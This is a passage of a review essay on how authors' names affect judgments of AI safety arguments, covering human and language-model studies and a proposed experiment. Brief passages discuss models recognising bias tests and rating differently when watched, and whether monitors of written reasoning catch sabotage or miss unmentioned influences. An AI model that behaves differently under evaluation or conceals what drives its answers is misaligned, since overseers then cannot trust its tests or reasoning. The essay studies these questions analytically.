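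Garfinkel doesn't object to deference in general. He thinks newcomers should give some weight to the views of a person who has studied the subject for years, but no more to Yudkowsky's than to those of any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. He supports this with some of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the likely result. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel says that he picked out bad predictions and that a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. He later wrote in a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that he should have dropped his overall claim about how much to defer, or defended it more explicitly.

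Garfinkel's only evidence of how much weight readers give Yudkowsky's name is his own impression and some anecdotes he found worrying. Yudkowsky's forecasting record is evidence of how much weight his name deserves, which is a separate question.

The reply to the charge of deference is that these readers argue in detail and criticize their most prominent figures. Garfinkel's post is itself a long criticism of Yudkowsky, published on one of the forums where people supposedly defer to him. It also describes Robin Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance, and later criticism by Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler of an argument central to Yudkowsky's 2016 introduction to AI risk. That argument drew conclusions about future AI from theorems about rational choice. Garfinkel knows of at least one prominent researcher whom the criticism convinced, and he notes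 that people seldom use the argument any more.

Some writers also try to prevent cascades. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wording for people who took their forecast from someone else, such as saying that they trust one researcher because she seems to have thought about it the most. One writer in *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum discussion, usually gives probabilities closer to what they believed before deferring to others.

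The charge and the reply could both be true. People who publish detailed criticism may differ from the many readers who never comment. A critic may also choose a target for its prominence. One LessWrong user admits to looking harder for flaws in popular posts because finding one there earns more status. If a famous name makes some readers more trusting and others more critical, the effects could cancel out in the average, as opposite reactions to a party label can.

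Searches turned up no experiment that showed these readers AI safety arguments under randomly assigned author names. One may exist, since people in this community often publish informal experiments as blog posts. Without such an experiment, nobody knows how much an author's prestige affects these readers' judgment of an argument, or whether a famous name helps weak arguments more than strong ones.

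### Names hidden from everyone or shown to everyone

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked about 3,000 of his readers to read an essay without seeing its author's name and then rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, including a draft by Alexander, and the fifth was a control essay about whether we live in a simulation.

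According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 67 percent of readers had no idea who had written their essay, 23 percent had a vague guess and about 10 percent were fairly sure. Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the control essay, but the four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect. A month later, concern had fallen back by about 0.2 points.

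In the notation used earlier, the experiment estimates

Y(AI essay, no name) − Y(control essay, no name)

whereas measuring the effect of showing the author's name would require

Y(AI essay, author's name) − Y(AI essay, no name)

No group saw an AI essay with its author's name, so we can't tell how much the names would have changed the result. They might have added nothing to the 0.5 points or doubled it. Comparing readers who felt sure of the author with the rest wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, since many of those who felt sure had probably read the essay before or already followed its author.

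The experiment suggests that an essay can change these readers' minds when its author isn't named. But they all knew that Alexander was running the experiment, and a commenter wondered whether it would work for somebody "less beloved". The control essay doesn't fully address this, because people who read an AI essay could guess what Alexander wanted them to conclude, while some who read the control essay told him they didn't see what it had to do with AI. Part of the 0.5 points could therefore be politeness or deference to Alexander.

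The experiment also provides little evidence about whether these readers can tell good arguments from bad ones. Alexander did not establish beforehand that any essay was better argued than the others, so the lack of a clear difference between them could mean they were about equally good. About 60 percent of participants were already fairly familiar with the debate, and many may have seen the main arguments before.

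Greg Kestin and Nate Soares studied an audience that knew who was speaking. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

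*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 of about 180 attendees who completed surveys before and after the event. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to 60–80 percent, and the mean rose from about 51 to 57 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, six gave a lower one and the rest did not change theirs.

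| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The larger increases among newcomers could have come from persuasive arguments, since newcomers had heard fewer of them before, or from deference to the speaker, since Garfinkel expects newcomers to defer most. Everyone heard the same arguments from the same man, so the survey can't separate the two explanations. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had found the arguments new and striking may have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

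There was no control group, so some of the increase may have come from thinking about the question for an hour or from wanting to give the answer the speaker would like. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and that the people who chose to attend were unusual. The attendees' median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the event's effect.

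### Experts and journalists as sources for the public

Studies of the general public come closer to varying the source, though the public may respond differently from regular readers of AI safety arguments. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

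AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third worst at raising estimates but third best in ratings of how compelling it was.

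Participants may have thought the irrelevant argument was a good argument about music, which would explain why it scored well on one measure and badly on the other. Another interpretation is that the public can't tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one. The rankings are also unreliable because only about 45 people in the main round would have read each argument. At the average rates, nine of them would have raised their estimate and seven would have lowered it, so a few people could move an argument several places.

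Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. This result is compatible with deference to experts, because the argument gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, so most people who deferred to the experts would have lowered theirs. Someone who started at 24 percent and gave the experts' figure half the weight would have moved to 14.5 percent, which would have counted as a failure to persuade.

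Even without the 5 percent figure, the item wouldn't have tested deference cleanly, because the experts' opinion was the whole argument. There were no separate reasons to keep the same while changing who endorsed them. A clean test would need to give everyone the same reasons and tell only some participants that experts accepted them.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomized the source of an argument about AI, although the subject was energy use. They assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts said that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and two said that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. For each message, one version cited a scientific source and the other cited a news article. The table shows how much each version changed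 the belief that AI would help the environment, compared with the control group, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Message | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the source made a difference of two points or less, compared with about 50 for changing the message. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the source significantly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge (p = 0.036), which could easily be due to chance.

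Some of the other estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful source effect. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by about 3 points when it cited the news, a figure implied by the combined result for both sources. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published p-values, runs from −2 to 11 points.

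The two labels were also similar. Brodeur and colleagues describe the news versions as journalists reporting on scientists' findings, and both versions contained the same figures, so a reader could reasonably trust them about equally. Neither version named an author, so the experiment did not test the effect of an author's prestige. The two messages also reached opposite conclusions rather than arguing well and badly for the same one, so the results don't show whether a scientific source would have made a poor argument more persuasive.

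### Hiding names and votes

LessWrong and the EA Forum show readers a post's karma, a score based on readers' votes, as well as its author's name. In 2012 the writer Gwern tested whether an early comment could influence how LessWrong readers voted. After he or another participating author published a post, the author flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, and added a stock reason such as "rigorous use of math" or "not enough math". The second account didn't vote on the post.

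In Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment*, the eight posts with a favorable comment had an average karma of 44 a month later, compared with 21 for the nine with an unfavorable one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and one very popular post by Alexander accounted for about half of it. Seventeen posts are too few to show whether the comments mattered. Even a clear result would have shown the influence of another reader's opinion, not of the author's name.

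Readers can hide these influences. LessWrong has an optional setting that conceals usernames until the reader hovers over them. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading both forums, has an "anti-kibitzer" button that hides names and karma. *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* describes another tool, which replaces each name with a colored bar so that readers can still follow who is replying to whom. A commenter pointed out that the order of comments can still reveal which ones are popular, although users can change the sort order.

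Some users think the forums should hide more by default. TurnTrout, in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, argues that seeing the author and score first makes it harder for readers to form their own opinion. He proposes moving both below the text and hiding the scores of new comments for an hour. Guthmann (2022), in *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, suggested that the EA Forum try hiding names for a week, while letting readers click to see who wrote a post. Joseph Lemien replied that he had seen merely good posts by influential people quickly get many more votes than similar posts by unknown authors. A source effect would produce this pattern, but Lemien judged the posts' quality himself after seeing the names.

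The main objection is that people need names and scores to decide what to read. The LessWrong user habryka raises it against TurnTrout's proposal, arguing that nobody has time to read everything before deciding what was worth reading. TurnTrout replies that readers could glance at the bottom of a comment first, but then they would still see the score before the text. The conflict is hard to avoid, since a reader who picks a post because Yudkowsky wrote it can't then judge it without knowing that.

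Guy Raveh raised a different objection to Guthmann's proposal, that people may write harmful things if they aren't accountable for them. Guthmann answered that letting readers click through to the author would preserve most of the accountability. Evan Gaensbauer thought anonymity was impossible for much of the EA Forum anyway, because organizations use the forum for fundraising, job advertisements and annual reports, which reveal who wrote them.

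An author's name can also be useful evidence of a post's quality after a reader has opened it. In a discussion of a proposed anonymous voting period, *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, one commenter said that status on LessWrong matched quality well enough that favoring high-status authors seldom led to mistakes. If so, the name may deserve considerable weight. But karma can't confirm that status matches quality, because fame may attract votes, as it may attract citations.

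### Why voluntary use gives no causal estimate

Another commenter in the same discussion wondered whether the site could compare votes cast with names hidden to votes cast with names visible. If users choose whether to turn the tool on, the comparison won't measure a source effect.

Suppose names have no effect on anyone's ratings. Half the readers are skeptics, who rate well-known authors' posts one point higher than other posts because they find them slightly better argued. The other half are enthusiasts, who rate them three points higher because they love the style. If only the skeptics hide names, well-known authors will have a three-point advantage among readers who see names and a one-point advantage among those who don't. An analyst comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that seeing names adds two points.

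Comparing the same person's votes with the name-hiding tool on and off would control for lasting differences between readers, but people choose when to use it. One user hides names in weeks when they expect to read a lot of posts and have less need to filter them. They might vote differently in those weeks because they have more time to think about each post. They would probably also read different posts, since they can't select them by author.

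People who dislike the LessWrong tool that hides names and scores stop using it, which makes its remaining users even less typical. One user hid the names and scores after joining the site, soon felt much less motivated to read anything, and turned them back on about a week later.

To measure the effect, the forums would have to decide at random which readers see the names, as the news site in Taylor and colleagues' experiment did. A commenter suggested testing TurnTrout's layout similarly, by showing it to only some users. Someone who had spent hundreds of hours on such tests replied that they had hardly ever learned anything useful from them.

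## Language models as judges and as credited authors

Language models are programs, such as ChatGPT, that have learned to produce text from a vast amount of human writing. Unlike a human reader, a model can judge the same essay repeatedly without remembering it, provided the researcher starts a new conversation for each request. It can therefore rate the essay under a famous name, an unknown name and no name, thousands of times if necessary. Its answers vary somewhat by chance, but averaging many of them gives a precise estimate of the source effect for that model and that essay.

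The method fails if earlier ratings stay in the conversation. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rate policy arguments from 0 to 1. In most runs, a model rated one argument seven times, once with no source and six times with the argument attributed to different German or Swiss politicians, institutes or advocacy groups. Claude gave one argument about AI and national security 0.65 with no source, 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association.

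In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Loi said the software reset the conversation between ratings. In an October revision, he reported that in 24 of the 26 runs the model had given all seven ratings in one conversation, with its previous answers in view. The 0.35 could therefore partly reflect the order of the sources or the model's earlier ratings. Loi withdrew his table of effect sizes and his claim that left-leaning sources received penalties about three times as large as those for conservative sources.

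Loi has since run a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings from six systems. In one comparison, a model rated a national-security argument lower when it was attributed to an anti-war organization than to a Republican student group. The study had no unsigned version, so it can't separate a penalty for one group from a bonus for the other.

### Statements from "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, from 0 to 100 percent, under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the others named a person, a person of a particular nationality, or a language model. The table shows how two of the source labels changed agreement, in percentage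 points, compared with no source.

| Model giving the rating | "A person from China" (international relations only) | A language model (all topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

Across all topics, the Chinese label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points, the largest drop of the four models, even though a Chinese company developed it. Crediting a statement to a language model had tiny effects, which were statistically significant because, with so many ratings, a difference of a third of a point is enough.

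Average agreement without a source was above 90 percent for nearly every combination of writer and rater, so a label could lower a rating far more than it could raise it. The experiment could easily have missed an increase in agreement from a trusted source. It also varied nationality rather than prestige, and it measured agreement, which is different from the quality of an argument.

### Economics papers under famous names

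*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tests how an author's prestige affects language models' ratings of papers. The researchers made 27 versions of each of 330 recent economics papers, 8,910 in all. Twenty versions carried different authors' names, ten belonging to leading economists and ten randomly generated. Six carried different universities, and one had no author information. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B rated the papers as reviewers for a top journal would, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

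GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of leading male economists than with no name (95 percent confidence interval about 0.31 to 0.47). That gap is larger than the one between its ratings of papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Gemma and LLaMA also favored the famous names, but Claude did not. All four models favored papers attributed to MIT and Harvard.

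Famous names raised the scores, but randomly generated names scored about the same as no name, so the models did not penalize unknown authors. Huber and colleagues' human reviewers did penalize the unknown author. Some of the models did, however, penalize less famous universities. Gemma gave lower ratings to papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa than to the same papers with no university listed.

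Three models gave the five leading female economists a smaller bonus than the five leading male ones. The difference may be due to fame rather than gender, because the women could be less famous than the men, and female names made no such difference among the random authors.

The bonuses are hard to compare between models. In the researchers' main test of paper quality, LLaMA gave an average rating of 5.72 out of 6, compared with 3.69 for GPT-4o mini, so there was little room for any author's name to raise LLaMA's ratings.

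### Error, reasonable inference or learned pattern

A model that scores work higher when it is credited to MIT could be making a reasonable inference, as could a human reviewer, but the experiment can't show how much of the increase is justified.

Deepseek Reasoner's treatment of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence is harder to defend. The model's agreement was 85 percent when the statement came from "a person" and 0 percent when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support China's claim to Taiwan. But someone who argues against her own government may be taking a risk, which is a reason to think she means it. Loi makes this point about arguments that disadvantage their authors, though he adds that it fails if the author label is false or the disadvantage is only apparent.

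Perhaps the model was judging whether a Chinese person would plausibly make this argument. Implausibility might be a good reason to doubt the label, but a wrong label doesn't make the argument weaker. Loi criticizes the models in his own studies for confusing the plausibility of the label with the strength of the argument.

The models were also inconsistent. Claude lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing when the argument came from a Social Democrat, explaining that the position didn't fit her party. But it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for opposing debt, explaining that the economic problem must be severe to overcome his ideology. Either response could be sensible in some circumstances, but Claude gave no rule for when a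 surprising source should raise or lower a rating. A model's explanation also may not describe what produced its rating.

Germani and Spitale suggest that models learn from their training text to expect people to agree with their governments. They also suggest that developers' later training may reward models for appearing politically sensitive. Loi suspects that models learn from human raters who sometimes admire consistency and sometimes admire people who disagree with their own side. Ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

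A learned pattern can also support a reasonable inference. A model might learn from its training text that MIT economists tend to write good papers, and this might be true. The pattern leads to errors when the model applies it to cases it doesn't fit, or still gives it too much weight after reading the paper.

Errors are easier to identify when a question has a known answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that attributes the same wrong answer to sources of increasing authority. The weakest version says that one source suggests the answer "might be" X, and the strongest says that according to the verified source, it is X. The wording also becomes more certain, so a model could be responding to that alone. Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem by quoting the same sentence and changing only whether the speaker is a verified expert source or the user.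 Even then, accepting the wrong answer isn't always a reasoning error, since trusting a verified expert is often sensible. It is more clearly an error if the model answers correctly when no source is mentioned.

### When a model recognizes the test

Developers often train models to be impartial. If a model receives the same argument several times under different names, or is asked to rate it "regardless of source", it has strong clues that someone is testing it for bias. It may then give equal ratings that it would not give in ordinary use. A journal using the model to screen submissions would send each paper once, under one set of names, without those clues. A test could therefore find no source effect in a model that regularly favored famous authors at the journal.

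Loi originally thought he had observed this. In the January version, he classified seven of 21 runs as spoiled, mostly because phrases such as "continuing with my comparative analysis" had revealed the test. He reported that the source effect had disappeared in all seven. He withdrew that explanation in October. Eight of the 26 runs in the revised paper have seven identical ratings, but similar wording also appeared in runs where the ratings varied widely. In two of the eight, the model wrote that it had judged the argument independently of its source, but only after it had finished rating.

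A simpler explanation for the identical ratings is that the first rating, say 0.72, is still in the conversation, so the model can repeat it whether or not it has recognized a test.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting a new conversation for each rating and telling the model, in a random subset of conversations, that it is taking part in a bias test. If recognition suppresses the source effect, the effect should be smaller in those conversations. The experiment wouldn't show how often models recognize a test without being told.

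### Why models can't stand in for human readers

Germani and Spitale's 192,000 ratings came from four models. Collecting more ratings from the same four would measure those models more precisely, but it wouldn't show how other models rate. The four didn't agree with each other, and neither did the four that Pataranutaporn and colleagues used, so a researcher who wanted to replace human readers with a model would first have to decide which model's ratings to use.

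Results for one model may not apply to its successors. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models took a given position on moral dilemmas far more often when the prompt described it as their own earlier judgment. The effect depended on the word "your" and was much smaller in newer models. The models used by Germani and Spitale and by Pataranutaporn and colleagues are old by the field's standards.

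Models may resemble people because they learned from what people wrote. If economists praise work from MIT and a model does the same, the model's preference isn't independent evidence that the work is good. Nor is it independent evidence of how strongly economists respond to MIT's name, because published text may be a poor guide to what reviewers do in private.

A model also reads whatever the researcher gives it, while a person may choose a paper because of its author or skim it when tired. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say they can't directly compare the size of their effects with those found in human reviewers, partly because the papers they tested had already been published, whereas Huber and colleagues' manuscript had not been peer reviewed and may have needed more work.

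### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Researchers have also varied whether people think the author is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that the author was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

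Most people believed the labels. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label thought an AI had written the message, and 89 percent of those who saw the human label thought a person had. Of those who saw no label, 39 percent guessed a human, 31 percent guessed an AI, and the rest were unsure.

Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made the message 1.0 point less persuasive than the human label (95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

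These results rule out a large average effect, but the AI label could still have reduced persuasion by up to 30 percent compared with the human label. Among people who believed their label, the estimated gap was larger, at 1.8 points (p = 0.063). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes more people from the human-label group than from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may differ. Older participants responded less to messages with the AI label than with the human label.

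Both labels described the author as an expert, so participants may have considered the two about equally competent. The result might not hold for poetry or fiction, where readers may have other reasons to care who wrote the text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) examines attribution bias in creative writing and concludes that both people and AI models prefer work attributed to humans. It also cites research in which readers who didn't know the source preferred AI-generated poems to poems by acclaimed poets.

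People can trust a human author more without being more persuaded. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 already agreed or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated him more trustworthy and reliable than ChatGPT.

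Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than altruistic advice did. That gap differed by about 2 points between advice credited to the philosopher and advice credited to ChatGPT, which was not statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published test, runs from roughly −13 to 9 points, so the experiment was too small to establish that the two sources were equally persuasive.

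In a second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues gave an AI adviser a good or bad reputation by first showing participants either sensible answers from it or absurd ones, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. Everyone then read competent advice from it on one of two dilemmas. The earlier answers strongly affected how people rated the adviser but had no detectable effect on how far they followed the new advice.

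A third experiment casts doubt on the natural interpretation that people ignored the source and responded to the reasons. The AI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Participants may have been willing to follow any advice that didn't seem ridiculous, or the recommendation alone may have reminded them of reasons they already knew, such as that people should keep their promises.

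## An experiment on AI safety readers: choosing arguments, names and participants

Researchers would have to test people who read AI safety arguments, because even thousands of ratings from language models can't show how those people respond to authors' names. Like Petty and colleagues in Missouri, they would have to vary both the author and the argument to separate their effects. They could write 16 short, unpublished arguments and show each one under one of four authors' names or no name. Each participant would read four arguments and judge how well the reasons support the conclusion.

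### Four disputes and sixteen texts

The arguments should address questions that still divided informed people in 2026, since readers have less reason to rely on an author's name when a question is settled. One is whether automated AI research will compound, with AI systems helping to build better systems that speed up research even more. Another is whether developers can rely on monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people or other programs can check for signs of a harmful plan. The other two could be whether tests before release reveal how a model will behave afterwards, and whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

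Each dispute needs an argument on each side, and each argument needs a sound version and a flawed one that differ in a single step. This makes 16 texts of about 300 words each. The table shows how this could work for two of the disputes, with invented figures.

| Conclusion | Step in the sound version | Step in the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| AI research will compound | Coding takes half of research time. If AI makes coding five times faster, research becomes about 1.7 times faster. | Coding takes half of research time. If AI makes coding five times faster, research becomes five times faster. |
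| AI research will not compound | Experiments take 80 percent of research time. If AI cannot reduce that time, research can become at most 1.25 times faster. | Experiments take 80 percent of research time. Even if AI halves that time, research can become at most 1.25 times faster. |
| Monitoring is reliable | Of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, 95 set off an alarm, so the monitor misses about 5 percent of such attempts. | Of 100 alarms, 95 were for real attempts at sabotage, so the monitor misses about 5 percent of such attempts. |
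| Monitoring is unreliable | When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 40 percent of the time, so it often omits what influenced the answer. | When a question contained a hint, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 40 percent of the time, so it often omits what influenced the answer. |

Speeding up coding does not shorten the half of research time spent on other work, so the total falls from 1 to 0.6, not to 0.2. Halving the time for experiments would raise the limit on research speed from 1.25 to 2.5 times. The share of alarms that are real does not show how many attempts set off no alarm. If there had been 1,000 attempts, the monitor would have missed 905. If a hint did not influence the answer, the model had no influence to mention.

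The finished texts should use published figures where they exist and label any others as hypothetical, because specialists would notice invented ones. An author's name can be good evidence that a figure is accurate, but anyone can check whether 1.7 follows from the figures on the page.

The flaws also have to be the right difficulty. Okike's planted errors were too hard to find, but if every reader spots a flaw, the author's name can have little effect. The researchers should test the texts on a small separate sample and keep the flaws that about half of the readers catch.

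The experiment needs arguments on both sides because people judge arguments more leniently when they already accept the conclusion. If every text were alarming about AI, AI safety readers might rate the flawed versions highly because they agreed with the conclusion, and researchers could mistake this for an inability to spot flaws.

### Judges from both sides

If the researchers used a pretest of persuasiveness to decide which arguments are strong, their definition of a strong argument would be circular, so they need judges to confirm that each flaw is real. Eight specialists could judge the arguments in each dispute, four who accept one conclusion and four who accept the other. They would read both versions of each argument, without authors' names and without knowing which version was meant to be sound, then choose the better-reasoned one and explain their choice.

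The researchers would keep a pair only if at least seven of the eight judges chose the sound version and identified the planted flaw. If all eight picked at random, at least seven would choose the sound version 3.5 percent of the time (9 chances in 256), and having to identify the flaw would make a pass by chance even less likely. Any seven judges would include at least three from each side, so a pair could not pass on the votes of one side alone.

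The experiment would compare only versions of the same argument, so the judges would not have to agree that the sound arguments on the two sides were equally good. Someone who expects AI research to compound may find the best opposing argument weak, but she can still say which version of it contains the mistake.

### Separating fame from allegiance

Well-known AI safety writers are usually alarmed about AI. If AI safety readers rate an argument higher when it carries such a writer's name, they may be responding to the writer's fame or to a sign that the writer is on their side.

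In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists, most of them mainstream. They randomly credited each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one, or nobody. Compared with statements credited to mainstream economists, agreement was 0.22 standard deviations lower when the name was less mainstream and 0.35 lower when there was no name. Agreement was therefore about 0.13 standard deviations higher with a less mainstream name than with none.

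Javdani and Chang used the two comparisons to distinguish ideological bias from authority bias. But a less mainstream economist may also be less famous or less respected by other economists, so switching the names could change authority along with ideology.

To vary them separately, the experiment on AI safety readers needs four kinds of author. Each byline would have the same format, giving the person's name, job and general view of AI, such as "has argued that AI could cause a catastrophe" or "has argued that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated". Suppose AI safety readers gave one argument these average ratings out of 10:

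| | Alarmed about AI | Not alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent author | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Unknown author | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Prominence adds 0.5 points in both columns, and being alarmed adds 1.5 in both rows. An experiment that compared only a prominent alarmed author with an unknown author who was not alarmed would show a gap of 2 points, and researchers might attribute all of it to prestige.

In the fifth condition, the text has no byline. This removes both the author's name and the description of the author's views, so comparing the unsigned text with the signed ones measures their combined effect.

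The prominent authors on each side should have similar standing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for instance, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and disagree about how dangerous AI is. The researchers should also match authors on gender, age and type of institution, because readers may respond to those too. Using four different people of each kind would make the results depend less on any one name.

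A writer well known on LessWrong may be unknown to a machine learning researcher, and his name would then affect her less for that reason alone. The researchers running the experiment could briefly survey people outside it to find authors whom, say, at least 80 percent of each group recognizes, and others whom fewer than 5 percent recognize. This rule might exclude some of the forum writers critics have in mind when they complain about deference. If so, the researchers could test those names separately, among AI safety readers only.

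### Three groups of readers

The AI safety readers could be people who have read LessWrong or the EA Forum at least monthly for the past year. The forums' operators could invite a random sample of active accounts. An open invitation in a post would be easier, but its author's name and popularity would affect who took part. Garfinkel worries most about deference among newcomers, so the sample should include enough recent arrivals to examine separately. Javdani and Chang did something similar in economics, where they also ran an experiment on 2,735 students in ten countries, summarized in LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?*

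One comparison group would be machine learning researchers from outside the community, chosen at random from people with recent conference papers. The other would be people who have publicly criticized arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many AI safety readers are also machine learning researchers, so the team would need a rule for classifying people before anyone reads a text. Critics are the smallest and least clearly defined group, and the researchers should identify them from their published work, because reading the texts might change the opinions people report afterward.

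The comparison groups are essential because a source effect among AI safety readers would not be surprising in itself, since finance reviewers, orthopaedic surgeons and economists have all shown one. If prominence adds 0.8 points among AI safety readers, 0.8 among machine learning researchers and 0.7 among critics, the AI safety readers are deferring about as much as the other two groups. If it adds 0.8 among AI safety readers but only 0.2 in the other two groups, the AI safety readers are deferring more.

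Including critics also helps show whether any allegiance effect is peculiar to AI safety readers. Those readers might add a point for a prominent author who is alarmed about AI and nothing for one who isn't, while critics do the reverse. Both groups would then be favoring famous people from their own side.

Names could clearly affect one group more than the other even if both were equally rational, because in the earlier algebra the weight a reader should give to a name depends on how accurately she judges arguments. Suppose both groups correctly expect prominent authors' arguments to be one point better, but machine learning researchers should give that expectation a weight of 0.2 and AI safety readers 0.5. The justified source effects are then 0.2 and 0.5 points. Ratings of the unsigned texts provide a rough check on this explanation, because they show how well each group distinguishes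 sound arguments from flawed ones without names.

### Showing readers a true name

Javdani and Chang credited many statements to people who had not made them. They defend deception in such experiments partly by arguing that some behavior can be studied only when people are caught off guard. False attributions would be riskier in AI safety, where the people named often use the same forums as the participants and could disown the texts within hours.

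Huber and colleagues avoided false attribution by using a paper with one famous and one unknown author. An experiment on AI safety readers can do the same by having four people write the texts for each dispute together. Two would be alarmed about AI and two would not, with one prominent and one unknown person on each side. The experimenters could then truthfully name any of the four as a co-author of any version.

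Even an author's real name can mislead readers, because they will probably assume that the author accepts the conclusion and stands behind the reasoning. In this experiment, authors would sometimes argue against their own views or plant a mistake. The instructions should therefore tell everyone that the authors wrote the texts for research, that the quality varies, and that a text may not express its author's opinion.

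The instructions should not reveal that the same four people wrote every version. A reader who knew this would have no reason to expect a better argument under the prominent name, so the experiment would test only whether she could ignore useless information. If she doesn't know, she can treat the name much as she would in ordinary reading, but the warning will probably make her rely on it less, so the experiment is likely to underestimate the source effect.

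Recruiting the authors may be the harder problem. A prominent researcher has little to gain from putting her name on a bad argument, and the researchers willing to write with their opponents may be the ones both sides already trust. If the experimenters can't assemble the teams, they can use other honest methods, but these answer different questions.

| Method | What the researchers compare | What they estimate |
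|---|---|---|
| Joint text | The same text under different true co-authors | The effect of the apparent author on a reader's whole judgment |
| True endorsement | The same text with and without news that a person accepts its conclusion | The effect of knowing who agrees |
| Name revealed later | One reader's ratings before and after seeing a true name | How far she revises an opinion she has already stated |
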